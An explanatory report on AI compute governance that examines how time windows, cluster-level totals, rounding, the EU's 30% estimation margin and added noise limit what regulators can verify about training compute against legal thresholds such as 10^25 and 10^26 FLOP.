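# How time windows, cluster totals and added noise affect what AI compute reports can verify

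## What an aggregate compute report contains and what it has to prove

An aggregate compute report gives the total or average amount of work a group of AI chips did over some period, without the detailed logs behind it. The amount may be measured in energy, chip-hours (one chip-hour is one AI chip in use for one hour) or floating-point operations. Several governments now place extra duties on AI developers according to how much computation went into training a model, and a regulator who wants to check a developer's count needs some evidence from the machines. A total is about the least intrusive evidence the regulator could ask for. How much it proves depends on the period it covers, whether it describes a cluster, a chip or a model, and whether anyone has added random noise to protect the developer's secrets.

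A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single calculation, typically the addition or multiplication of two numbers. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, liken a quantity of FLOP to the distance a car has travelled, whereas FLOP per second is a speed. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of an Nvidia A100 chip with a peak speed of 312 trillion FLOP per second, which would perform 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP if it ran at that speed for a week. No real training run sustains peak speed, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. The share of peak speed that a workload achieves is its utilisation. At 40% utilisation, the chip would perform about 7.5 × 10^19 FLOP in a week.

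### Why laws count training compute

Legislators who want stricter rules for the most capable models need a way to identify them, preferably before release. Heim and Koessler argue that training compute is the best first filter available. Researchers have found that a model's prediction error falls predictably as its training compute rises, a pattern described by scaling laws. Lower error tends to bring new capabilities, some of them dangerous. Developers can estimate compute before training starts. A developer who cheats by using less compute generally gets a weaker model. Compute also rises with cost, so the filter leaves out small firms. Finally, outsiders such as cloud companies can check compute use without seeing proprietary details, and aggregate reports have to make such checks possible.

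Nobody in this literature treats compute as a precise measure of danger. Pistillo and colleagues want a compute threshold only to trigger further scrutiny. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) points out that a capability which takes 10^26 FLOP of training in one design might take only 10^24 in another that computes for longer when it answers. Answering users also complicates verification, because it can run on the same chips as training, so a cluster's total may mix the two.

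The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The model's provider must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 through Order 14148 (Lu, 2025, *Compute Monitoring*).

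Three states have since adopted the same 10^26 threshold, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, the date the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) gave when the governor signed it. New York's governor signed the final RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and the law firm Davis Polk gives its starting date as 1 January 2027. Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with an act that also starts on 1 January 2027, according to the technology regulation tracker Digital Policy Alert. Of the three laws, only California's is in force as of December 2026.

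Which computation counts towards the threshold matters as much as where the threshold is set. The California statute, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. The bill text from the New York State Senate (2026) has the same wording. The EU also counts cumulatively and accepts an estimate within a 30% margin. Heim and Koessler had argued for counting only the large initial run, because fine-tuning usually added about 1% and developers repeat it many times. Under a cumulative count, the computation for one model may be spread across different months and clusters.

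SB 53 does not include a compute figure among the things a developer must publish about a new model. It does require California's Department of Technology, when recommending changes to the definitions, to consider whether parties other than the developer could verify them, which they cannot do at present. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviewed the EU, US and UK approaches and found that all rely on self-reported figures, with no independent technical check that a figure is accurate or that a developer has disclosed every relevant run.

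### From billing records to chip counters

In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) give the most detailed account of the information such a check could use. They interviewed cloud companies and read their privacy policies to find out what a compute provider (a firm that supplies computing power to AI developers) already records about its customers. These records range from coarse to detailed.

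| Kind of record | Examples | Does the provider have it? | Can the customer distort it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing | Type and number of chips, hours of use | Yes | Very hard or impossible |
| Cluster readings | Power draw, network traffic between machines | Yes, for maintenance | Yes, probably at some cost in performance |
| Machine and chip readings | Utilisation of chip cores, memory traffic, counts of instructions | Some providers do | Yes, probably at some cost in performance |
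| Contents of the workload | Code, training data, settings of the training run | No, by design | Not applicable |

Billing records can be used to make what Heim and colleagues call a theoretical estimate, which is the chips' peak speed multiplied by the hours of use and an assumed utilisation. In their example, a customer who wants to reach 10^26 operations in 90 days at 34% utilisation needs around 60,000 Nvidia H100 chips. With a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second, roughly the H100's in 16-bit arithmetic, about 38,000 chips would be enough. A difference of that size is normal when an estimate depends on assumed speeds.

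An empirical estimate replaces the assumptions with readings from the hardware. Chips contain performance counters that record, among other things, how many instructions they have executed. Providers that cannot read these counters can use power draw instead, but the estimate is rough because power does not rise in proportion to computation. Even a perfect counter does not show which model an operation served. Assigning measured computation to a particular model or job is a separate task, called attribution.

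### Why developers want the logs kept private

A more detailed compute record reveals more to any outsider who reads it. Heim and colleagues expected a large training run in 2024 to use tens of thousands of chips at fairly constant utilisation, have little contact with the internet, and produce traffic patterns between chips that depend on how the developer divided the work among them. A regulator would use these features to recognise training, but a competitor with the same log could work out how many chips the run took, how efficiently the developer used them and how it split up the model.

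Experiments suggest that this worry is reasonable. A public dataset from the MIT Supercloud holds chip and machine readings for more than 3,000 workloads. Heim and colleagues report that classifiers trained on it could tell ten model architectures apart with 95% accuracy, without access to the code. Studies of other kinds of high-performance computing reached similar accuracy, in some cases from power draw alone. The researchers mostly ran the workloads themselves, under more uniform conditions than a commercial cluster would offer. Accuracy would probably be lower in practice, but a competitor can still profit from a reasonably good guess.

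Logs also contain business information. Knowing when a long training run ended can help a reader guess the model's release date. Computation spent on answering users rises with the number of copies of a model in service and how fast they run, so it is a fair indicator of demand.

Lu describes how Amazon, Microsoft and Google let customers encrypt their data and hold the keys themselves, and sell "confidential computing", which isolates a running program even from the cloud operator. Lu argues that a US government demand for access to such data could amount to an unconstitutional search, while a duty to report objective measures, such as the processing power a customer used or the length of a training run, would probably survive a challenge. The California and New York laws also protect confidentiality by letting a developer black out trade secrets in the documents it publishes, provided it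 keeps the full versions for five years.

Heim and colleagues propose a similar compromise. Regulators could obtain high-level usage data on request, and the provider would keep the detailed records confidential unless an enforcement case required them. An aggregate-only regime would keep those records confidential even in enforcement cases.

### An example cluster

Some invented numbers make it possible to see what a regulator could do with the totals alone. Take a cluster of 100,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, running at 40% utilisation. Its working speed is

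100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^19 FLOP per second.

Each chip-hour then corresponds to 1.44 × 10^18 FLOP, and the cluster passes the legal thresholds quickly.

| Time at full use | Computation (FLOP) | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 3.5 × 10^24 | 2.4 million |
| 2.9 days | 10^25 (EU threshold) | 6.9 million |
| 29 days | 10^26 (US state threshold) | 69 million |
| 1 year | 1.26 × 10^27 | 876 million |

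Suppose the operator reports a total of 1.04 × 10^26 FLOP for a 30-day month. Training one model could have used nearly all of it, crossing the US threshold. Ten models could have used 1.04 × 10^25 each, just above the EU threshold, or eleven could have used 9.4 × 10^24 each and stayed below it. Or the cluster could have trained nothing and only answered user queries. The report would be identical in every case. The regulator can conclude only that no single model received more than 1.04 × 10^26 FLOP from this cluster in this month.

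An upper limit of this kind is useful when it is low. If a small cluster's total for the month were 8 × 10^24 FLOP, no model could have crossed the EU threshold using only that cluster in that month. A model could still have crossed it if it had also been trained in an earlier month or on another provider's chips.

The upper limit also depends on the utilisation the regulator assumes. A regulator who receives only chip-hours and assumes 40% utilisation will put the example cluster at 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP a day. If the developer's engineers achieve 50%, the true figure is 4.3 × 10^24 and the limit is too low. The regulator can avoid this error by assuming peak speed, but the limit then rises to 8.6 × 10^24 a day, two and a half times the limit at 40%. At peak speed, the cluster would reach the EU threshold in 28 hours.

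### Two questions for the regulator

Ansari's complaint about self-reporting covers two problems that call for different evidence. The total that a developer declares for a particular model may be inaccurate. The reports may also be incomplete because the operator left out a training run altogether (an undeclared run).

A cluster total does very little to verify that a developer's declared figure is accurate. Suppose the developer declares 8 × 10^24 FLOP for a model, which is under the EU threshold. The example cluster's annual total of 1.26 × 10^27 FLOP is as compatible with that declaration as with a true figure ten times higher. The total could expose a false declaration only if the declared figure exceeded the whole cluster's output, and a developer trying to avoid regulation has no reason to exaggerate. Checking the declared figure requires attributing computation to the model.

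Completeness looks more promising, because the regulator can subtract the declared uses from the measured total. If the operator has declared every use of the cluster, the two should match, and any remainder needs an explanation. But one per cent of the example cluster's year is 1.26 × 10^25 FLOP, which exceeds the EU threshold. An operator could therefore account accurately for 99% of the year's computation and still have room for an undeclared run that the law covers. To exclude a run of 10^25 FLOP this way, the regulator would need the two totals to agree to within 0.8%. For a run of 10^26 FLOP, the tolerance is 7.9%. Failed runs, tests and small measurement errors could plausibly account for a 0.8% difference even if the operator is acting in good faith.

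Subtraction also works only if the total covers all the chips. Ansari notes that each provider's billing data cover only that provider and leave out chips on a developer's own premises. Heim and colleagues warn that when the provider and the developer are the same firm, or close partners, they have unusually strong reasons to agree on a false report because both gain from fast progress. A cloud company's invoice is therefore better evidence than a developer's account of its own machines.

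### Window, level and noise

The designer of a reporting scheme can change these results in several ways. The first is the reporting window, the period that each total covers. Suppose an operator says the example cluster was idle for maintenance on the first three days of March, when it was actually training a model at full speed. The hidden run adds 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP to the annual total, a rise of less than 1% that nobody would notice. Daily totals would show about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP on each of those three days, instead of a figure near zero.

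The level of reporting is a separate choice. For the same 30-day month, a cluster-level report is one number, 1.04 × 10^26. A chip-level report has 100,000 numbers of about 10^21 each. A model-level report might assign 6 × 10^25 to one model, 3 × 10^25 to a second and the remaining 1.4 × 10^25 to answering users. Only the model-level figures can be compared directly with a legal threshold, but they are also where the regulator relies most on the operator to say how the compute was divided.

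Before publication, the operator or a trusted third party can add a random number, called noise, to a total so that readers cannot work out the exact figure. Differential privacy is the standard way to define this protection precisely. Suppose the noise typically raises or lowers a total by about 10^24 FLOP. A model with a true total of 5 × 10^24 will still almost certainly appear below the EU threshold. A model at 9.5 × 10^24 may well appear as 10.3 × 10^24, and the reverse can also happen. Around the threshold there is therefore an undecidable band, a range of true totals that the regulator cannot reliably distinguish from a total exactly at the threshold. More noise protects the developer better but widens the band.

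## The EU rule: one total per model, accurate to within 30%

The EU's AI Act also has an undecidable band, although nobody adds noise to the figures. The provider of a model (the company that puts it on the European market) estimates one compute total for it, which may be off by up to 30%. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) sets out both the method and the margin.

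The guidelines do not bind providers, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. The Commission can impose fines from 2 August 2026, according to its summary for companies, *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office, which enforces these rules for the Commission, sent its first formal requests to model providers on 24 August.

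For now, providers rely on the European Commission's guidelines. The Commission's website still offers the July 2025 text and lists no amended version. Legislators amended the AI Act in 2026, partly because technical standards were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note last updated in October 2026, reports that the Commission had not yet requested standards for general-purpose models.

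### What goes into the total

The Act's preamble covers computation that is meant to make the model more capable before its release, for example in the large initial run (pre-training), in fine-tuning or in generating synthetic data (training data produced by a model). The European Commission derives a general rule from this, which is to count all computation that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. It then applies the rule to difficult cases.

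| Computation | Counts towards the total? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data | Yes, including samples the provider threw away |
| Training other models whose weights (learned numbers) the provider merged or reused | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training a "parent" model whose outputs teach the new one | No |
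| Training auxiliary models, such as one that scores answers | No |
| Evaluations and safety tests | No |
| Exploratory research and failed experiments | No |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | No |

A provider who generates 100 private samples and trains on the best ten counts the compute used to generate all 100. If someone else had published the same samples, that compute would legally count as zero, because nobody can reliably tell public synthetic data from other public data.

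The exclusions make sense if the total is meant to measure the compute that made the model capable. But they make the total harder to check from outside, because the same chips also do the excluded work. If the example cluster spends three days training a model and another three on failed experiments, its chip-hours and power draw will cover six days, while a total reported correctly under the rule will cover only three.

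Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) foresaw this difficulty in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre. They advised against excluding particular techniques from the definition, since a hardware reading cannot show which technique used which FLOP. But their own proposal excludes failed experiments and all reusable synthetic data. Because that includes private data, the proposal is narrower than the Commission's rule on synthetic data.

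### The hardware formula

A provider may use any method of estimation that meets the accuracy requirement. The European Commission describes two, and the first starts from the chips:

C = N × L × H × U

C is the training compute, N the number of chips, L the time in seconds, H the peak speed of one chip in FLOP per second, and U the average utilisation. Three days of training on the whole example cluster come to

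100,000 × 259,200 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP.

The formula assumes that every chip works for the whole period. When the number of chips changes, the provider applies the formula to each stretch with a constant number and adds the results. Here is a model that the example cluster trains in stages, always at 40% utilisation:

| Stage | Chips | Days | Computation (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 100,000 | 1 | 3.5 × 10^24 |
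| More pre-training on part of the cluster | 60,000 | 2 | 4.1 × 10^24 |
| Fine-tuning | 20,000 | 4 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| Total | | 7 | 1.04 × 10^25 |

No stage reaches half the threshold, but the model crosses it.

For a mixture of chip types, the provider calculates H as an average weighted by the number of chips of each type. Peak speed also depends on how many bits the chip uses to store each number, and roughly doubles when that falls from 16 to 8. The guidelines count all operations equally, whatever their precision, so the example cluster would reach 10^25 operations in about 35 hours instead of 69 if it trained in 8-bit arithmetic at the same utilisation. A regulator who knows the chips and the hours but not the number format could misestimate the total by a factor of two.

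Utilisation, U, is even harder to know from outside. In one of the Commission's worked examples, a language model took 370,000 hours on H100 chips with a peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second. The Commission took the hours from the model's published description but assumed a utilisation of 50%, which gives 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. Erben and colleagues put the usual range for language models at 20% to 60%, which would put the same run between 2.6 × 10^23 and 7.9 × 10^23 FLOP. The developer can measure its own utilisation, but outsiders sometimes have to guess even the chip type. In *Estimation*, the research organisation Epoch AI describes how it fills gaps in public data, including by inferring the chip type from the developer and the year.

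### Counting from the model's size and data

The other formula needs no information about hardware:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters (also called weights), and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter needed to train on each token. The forward pass, in which the model processes the token, takes about two operations per parameter: one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change, takes about four. Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 8.3 trillion tokens would therefore take almost exactly the amount of compute set as the EU threshold.

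The shortcut leaves out some of the work a language model does to relate the words of a text to each other, and that work grows with the length of the text. Erben and colleagues checked how much this matters for Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters. Meta trained it mostly on texts of about 8,000 tokens, with about 5% of the training on texts of 131,000. The shortcut gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and a detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25, about 7% more. They reasonably call this a small discrepancy, but a 7% increase would take a model that the shortcut puts at 9.5 × 10^24 over the EU's 10^25 threshold. Both figures are calculated from the model's design, so the comparison tests the shortcut but not how well either figure agrees with readings from the chips.

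In some models, each token passes through only part of the network. For these, P should include only the parameters active for a given token. If a fifth are active, using the total parameter count overstates the compute fivefold.

The formula also helps explain why the table above excludes repeated calculations, which may seem odd. A chip normally has to keep the intermediate results of the forward pass until the backward pass needs them. Developers short of memory let the chip discard these results and calculate them again. Repeating the entire forward pass adds two operations to the six in the formula, so an accurate hardware counter would show 33% more operations than the provider has to report.

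### What 30% means at the threshold

The estimate must be, in the provider's best judgement, accurate within a margin of 30% "of the reported estimate". If the report is R, the true total therefore lies between 0.7 R and 1.3 R. A true total of exactly 10^25 could be reported as anything from 10^25 / 1.3 to 10^25 / 0.7, or about 7.7 × 10^24 to 1.43 × 10^25.

| Reported total | True total, if the report is within the margin | Position relative to 10^25 |
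|---|---|---|
| 7.0 × 10^24 | 4.9 × 10^24 to 9.1 × 10^24 | Below |
| 9.0 × 10^24 | 6.3 × 10^24 to 1.17 × 10^25 | Unknown |
| 1.2 × 10^25 | 8.4 × 10^24 to 1.56 × 10^25 | Unknown |
| 1.5 × 10^25 | 1.05 × 10^25 to 1.95 × 10^25 | Above |

The undecidable band is wide because errors can go in either direction. A report of 7.7 × 10^24 could come from a model exactly at the threshold, or from one with a true total of only 5.4 × 10^24 whose provider overestimated. In the worst case, the band runs from 5.4 × 10^24 to 10^25. A full-speed run on the example cluster crosses it between the 37th and the 69th hour.

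The European Commission allows the 30% margin partly because providers may have to estimate compute before training ends. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, which may well be before the run has started. Providers must also document their method, assumptions and uncertainty.

Even so, the margin lets a provider choose the estimate that suits it. At 40% utilisation, the three-day run comes to 1.04 × 10^25 and the provider has to notify, but at 35% it comes to 9.1 × 10^24, which is below the threshold. Both figures are defensible if the provider has not measured utilisation precisely. The AI Office could question the 35%, but it could not show from the total alone that the provider had done anything wrong.

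An error of 30% is tolerable if the threshold is meant to pick out the largest models, because, as Erben and colleagues point out, compute thresholds work on a scale of factors of ten. The Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk on other grounds, so a dangerous model slightly below the threshold could still be designated. The error is a real weakness only if developers deliberately design models to finish just below 10^25 FLOP, in which case the regulator would want a more accurate measure.

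### Averages instead of logs for every chip

Of the two methods, Erben and colleagues mainly recommend the hardware formula for regulation. It is simple, it works with any training technique, and using it reveals less than reporting the size of the model and its dataset would. In principle, the supporting evidence would be a utilisation log for every chip over the whole run.

The study suggests that regulators accept the average number of chips taking part, the average utilisation and the total running time instead of individual logs for each chip. It estimates that in a cluster of 100,000 chips, some piece of hardware fails about every 30 minutes. This fits Meta's experience with Llama 3, which had a failure roughly every three hours on 16,384 chips, about a sixth as many. At the estimated rate, a 90-day run would have more than 4,000 interruptions, making individual logs for 100,000 chips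 very hard to submit or read. The failures themselves have little effect on accuracy, since they lowered Meta's utilisation by an estimated 1%.

Multiplying the average number of chips by their average utilisation can understate a run's compute. Suppose utilisation in the staged run above was 50% in the first stage, 40% in the second and 25% during fine-tuning. Adding up the stages gives 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP. If the provider instead reports plain daily averages over the seven days, the figures are 42,900 chips and 33% utilisation, which multiply to 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP. The total is too low because the four days of fine-tuning pull down average utilisation even though few chips were running. This error is within the 30% allowed, but it puts the reported total below the threshold. Weighting utilisation by chip-hours raises the average to 39% and removes the problem, so a regulator that accepts averages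 should specify which kind.

Even individual logs cannot fully separate two jobs that share a chip, because current tools cannot measure how much of the chip's utilisation belongs to each. If a chip trains one model in 16-bit arithmetic while it answers users of another in 8-bit, the log shows a single percentage. The study recommends calculating with the peak speed of the smaller format, which can overstate the total by up to a factor of two but will not understate it. A provider could also keep separate chips for the work that counts towards the total, though this might add some communication overhead between machines. Sharing is probably rare in the largest training runs, where memory is too tight for it.

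### Checking one estimate against the other

The two formulas use different inputs, so a regulator can ask for both figures and compare them. Erben and colleagues wanted to make both compulsory and use their geometric mean to decide whether a model is over the threshold. An annex to the study uses the harmonic mean instead, which makes little difference. The Commission lets providers choose one method, but the AI Office can still request the inputs for the other because the Act gives it the power to demand documents.

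The choice of estimation method can decide whether a model's reported compute is above or below the 10^25 FLOP threshold. For example, a provider might estimate 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP from parameters and tokens, and 1.19 × 10^25 from hardware use. If the true total is the geometric mean of the two, just over 10^25, both estimates are within the 30% margin and the provider may submit the lower one.

A gap of that size is common. Across 23 models with both estimates, the study found that they differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68. Earlier work by Jaime Sevilla, one of its co-authors, had found that the methods usually agree and differ by at most a factor of two, even when some inputs are guesses. Honest estimates can differ this much because recalculated forward passes can add a third to the hardware figure, long texts can add several per cent that the shortcut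 misses, and assuming 40% utilisation when the true figure was 30% adds another third.

The study therefore treats only a disagreement of more than tenfold as evidence that a provider has broken the rules. For smaller disagreements, the regulator would ask the provider to justify its figures in more detail. But a provider that used 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP and declares 9 × 10^24 is wrong by only a factor of two, which is within the normal disagreement between methods.

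A provider that falsifies the inputs to both formulas can make the two estimates agree. If the example cluster trains a model with 200 billion parameters on 25 trillion tokens, the run takes 8.7 days and uses 3 × 10^25 FLOP. The provider could instead declare 7.5 trillion tokens and 2.6 days. The parameter formula and the hardware formula would then both give 9 × 10^24 FLOP, a closer match than most honest providers could achieve. Erben and colleagues accept that comparing figures from the same provider cannot detect fraud, and that direct verification would require the regulator or a trusted third party to have access to the hardware.

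They do propose one test that uses no figures from the provider. Since performance rises fairly predictably with compute, a regulator could estimate a model's compute from its benchmark scores and investigate any model that does far better than expected from its declared total. In the invented case, the true total is more than three times the declared one, so the gap might be visible in the scores. But a better training method could also explain high scores, and the study stresses that methods keep improving. The test would therefore give the regulator a reason to ask questions, but wouldn't prove that the declared total was wrong.

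### Checking against the cloud provider's records

As a second check, Erben and colleagues propose that the regulator compare the provider's declaration with the records of the cloud company that rented out the chips, because those records are harder for the provider to falsify.

In the fraudulent case above, the declared 9 × 10^24 FLOP corresponds to 6.25 million chip-hours, but the invoice would show 20.8 million. The provider would have to explain the other 14.6 million, and could attribute them to activities on the Commission's list of exclusions, such as failed experiments, evaluations or training an auxiliary model. Like any cluster total, the invoice only sets an upper limit on the size of the run. According to the study, a closer figure would need a wide range of more detailed measurements.

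The obstacles are more legal than technical. Around 75% of data centres are outside Europe, and it is unclear whether the Act allows the Commission to demand such records. Erben and colleagues suggest a voluntary version, in which a model provider asks its cloud company for the data and submits them as proof of compliance. This would suit honest providers, but the provider in the example would presumably not request the data. The check is also weaker when the two companies are closely linked or when a developer splits a run between several clouds.

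If a provider never declares a model, there is no reported total to check. For these models, the study instead considers how to identify who could have trained them, using identity checks on large cloud customers and a register of large clusters. The revoked US executive order had required companies to report clusters with a peak above 10^20 FLOP per second, a threshold exactly equal to the example cluster's peak.

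### Rounding on the documentation form

The EU also limits how precise the reported figures must be. Companies that sign the Code of Practice, a voluntary set of commitments for complying with the Act, record their figures on a *Model Documentation Form*. They hand over entries only on request, under the Act's confidentiality rules. The AI Office is entitled to more precise figures than the national authorities, which supervise AI products in each member state.

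| Entry | For the AI Office | For national authorities |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | At least two significant figures | Order of magnitude |
| Training time | Days and chip-days, at least one significant figure each | Under 1 month, 1–3, 3–6 or over 6 months |
| Parameters | At least two significant figures | A range, such as 100 to 500 billion |
| Training data | At least two significant figures | At least one significant figure |
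| Energy | At least two significant figures | At least two significant figures |

Rounding to two significant figures turns every estimate from 9.95 × 10^24 to 1.05 × 10^25 into 1.0 × 10^25. The three-day run on the example cluster, at 1.04 × 10^25, is over the threshold but would appear on the form as exactly at it. Rounding hides at most three and a half hours of the cluster's time above the threshold, which is small compared with the 30% margin. A provider can also give more digits.

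Training time is rounded more coarsely. At 40% utilisation, 10^25 FLOP takes about 289,000 chip-days on the example cluster, and the provider may enter 3 × 10^5. That entry covers anything from 250,000 to 350,000 chip-days, or from 8.6 × 10^24 to 1.21 × 10^25 FLOP. So even if the AI Office knows the utilisation, it cannot use the entry to decide whether a model near the threshold exceeds it. Parameter and token counts give a better estimate, because rounding to two figures changes each by at most 5% and their product by at most about 10%. This works only for models that use all their parameters on every token, because providers report the total number of parameters, not the active number.

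How much an order of magnitude tells a national authority depends on how the provider rounds, which the form doesn't specify beyond giving an example, 10^24. If the provider keeps the exponent and drops the rest, 9.9 × 10^24 becomes 10^24 and 1.1 × 10^25 becomes 10^25. Because the legal threshold, 10^25, is itself a power of ten, the authority then learns which side of it the estimate falls on and very little else. That is close to ideal for confidentiality. If the provider rounds to the nearest power of ten instead, both figures become 10^25, as does everything between about 3 × 10^24 and 3 × 10^25, so a report of 10^25 doesn't show whether the estimate is above or below the threshold.

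The energy entry partly undoes the protection of giving compute only as an order of magnitude. National authorities receive energy consumption to two significant figures, so a reader who knows roughly how much computation the chips perform per unit of energy can estimate compute more precisely than the form states it. Energy may not be an independent check on compute, because a provider that does not know the model's consumption may estimate it from the computing resources used. The two figures would then agree because one was derived from the other.

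## Time windows: finding a training run split across periods and accounts

A compute threshold applies to all of a model's training, but periodic reports divide that compute among reporting periods. If a developer spreads a run of 10^26 FLOP evenly over two quarters, each quarterly total includes only 5 × 10^25 FLOP from the run. A regulator who compares each quarter separately with the threshold will miss the run, even if both totals are exact.

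### Fixed windows, rolling windows and running totals

The result depends partly on where each window starts and stops. Fixed windows follow the calendar, for example January to March. A rolling window covers a set period, such as the latest 90 days, and moves forward every day, so every 90-day stretch gets its own total. A running total starts at zero and never resets. The table below applies all three to runs of 10^26 FLOP on the example cluster, treating a quarter as 90 days.

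| Run of 10^26 FLOP | Largest quarterly total | Largest 90-day total | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 days at full speed, within one quarter | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 29 days at full speed, half in each of two quarters | 5 × 10^25 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 180 days on 16,000 chips, over two quarters | 5 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^25 | 10^26 |

With fixed windows, a developer can hide a run just by choosing when to start it. A full-speed run of slightly under 58 days, centred on the end of a quarter, uses almost 2 × 10^26 FLOP but leaves both quarters below the threshold.

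Rolling windows remove the boundary between reporting periods, but a developer can still keep each window's total low by training slowly. A developer using 32,000 chips stays below 10^26 FLOP in every 90-day window, yet performs 4 × 10^26 FLOP in a year.

A running total also catches the slow run, but it eventually catches nearly every other customer too, because it can only rise. A company that rents 10,000 chips and uses them only to answer user queries would pass 10^26 operations after 289 days. To be legally meaningful, the running total has to cover a single model, which requires attributing compute to that model.

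The regulator could instead keep the fixed windows and lower the figure that triggers questions. A run no longer than a quarter touches at most two quarters, so at least half of it falls in one of them, and a trigger of 5 × 10^25 per quarter would catch every such run of 10^26. An 18-month run can touch seven quarters, so the trigger would have to fall to a seventh of the threshold, or about 1.4 × 10^25. About 4,600 of the example cluster's chips do that much work in a quarter, so a regulator that wants to catch longer runs will also have to question a larger number of ordinary customers.

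### Which reports belong together

Adding up compute across time windows works only if the regulator knows which reports to add. Suppose one report shows 5 × 10^25 FLOP in the first quarter and another shows the same in the second. If both are for the same model, that model has reached the 10^26 threshold. If the reports share only a customer, 10^26 is an upper limit on what any one of the customer's models received from those chips. Without either link, the regulator has no basis for adding the two reports, and each is only half the threshold.

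A provider could identify each customer by a code instead of a name, as long as the code stays the same from one quarter to the next. If ten customers each report 5 × 10^25 under a new code every quarter, a reader can't tell which first-quarter and second-quarter reports come from the same customer. The code must also be the same at every provider, or a developer could escape notice by splitting the run between two cloud companies.

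A permanent customer code reveals more than a single total would. Anyone who obtained the reports could follow one customer's growth for years, and might guess the customer's identity from a well-known product launch. Linking reports by customer also fails if one company trains a model halfway and gives the weights to a second company to finish.

### The US proposal for quarterly reports

In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, proposed a rule on quarterly reporting under President Biden's executive order. The text in the Federal Register (2024) would have required a company to notify the Bureau by email if it was doing, or planned to do within six months, either of two things:

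- conducting a training run of more than 10^26 operations;
- acquiring, developing or coming into possession of a cluster with a theoretical peak above 10^20 operations per second, whose machines were linked at more than 300 gigabits per second.

One more chip would have made the example cluster reportable. Two separate sites with 60,000 chips each would not have met the cluster test if they were connected only by slower links.

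The threshold of 10^26 applied to each training run, and the quarter only determined when companies filed. A company would have had to report a run spread evenly over two quarters just as it would a run of the same size that finished in a month. The company had to add up the run's compute itself, which avoids the problem with windows but means the regulator has to trust the company's arithmetic and honesty.

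Notifications were due on 15 April, 15 July, 15 October and 15 January, and each covered plans for the following six months. Reporting plans in advance matters because a training run can be much shorter than a quarter. If the example cluster started a 29-day run on 20 April, a report on past activity would reach the Bureau in July, about two months after the run ended. Under the proposal, the company would have had to announce the run by 15 April if it had already planned it. A company that decided on 1 May to start a run the next day could still have finished before its next filing date.

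The notification did not have to include a compute total. The Bureau would have replied with questions, which the company would have had 30 days to answer. The compulsory topics included training activities, security, ownership of the model's weights and safety test results, but not specifically the amount of compute used. After a notification, a company with nothing further to report would have had to confirm this for seven quarters in a row, so the Bureau would not have had to infer it from silence.

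The definition of a training run covered "any process by which an AI model learns from data using computing power", including pre-training and fine-tuning, but did not say whether to add successive processes together. A developer who used 7 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and 4 × 10^25 for fine-tuning might have argued that these were two runs, both below the threshold. The later state laws close this gap by counting operations cumulatively.

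The Bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds, and that all the new respondents together would spend 5,000 hours a year on the survey. The proposal never became a binding rule. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an archive entry based on a November 2024 copy, lists it as proposed and not finalised. President Trump revoked the underlying executive order in January 2025. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) records that he also told officials to review everything done under the revoked orders and to rescind, replace or amend it as appropriate.

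Some still advocate regular reporting, including Lifland (2026), who argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that third-party auditors should verify what companies report about their use of compute. The Commerce proposal had no such check. A developer who split a run among several cloud accounts and didn't report it would have broken the rule, but nothing in the quarterly emails would have revealed it.

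### What cloud providers would have to record

Dividing up computation to avoid regulation is called compute structuring, after the banking term for breaking a large transfer into small ones to avoid anti-money-laundering checks. In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist (2026) propose a way to find it in cloud companies' records. They consider three tactics. A developer can train the model in a sequence of jobs, each starting from the partly trained weights of the one before. It can also use several accounts to train copies of the model in parallel and exchange updates between them. Or it can disguise training as something else, such as a weather simulation.

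The method rests on five assumptions:

1. Fewer than ten cloud providers can host the largest training runs.
2. Providers can record each job's hardware, duration, network traffic and similar readings without looking at the customer's code or data.
3. Providers can verify who their customers are.
4. Providers can share key facts about large jobs with each other or with a central body, using codes instead of legal names.
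5. Developers want to finish a model in a reasonable time.

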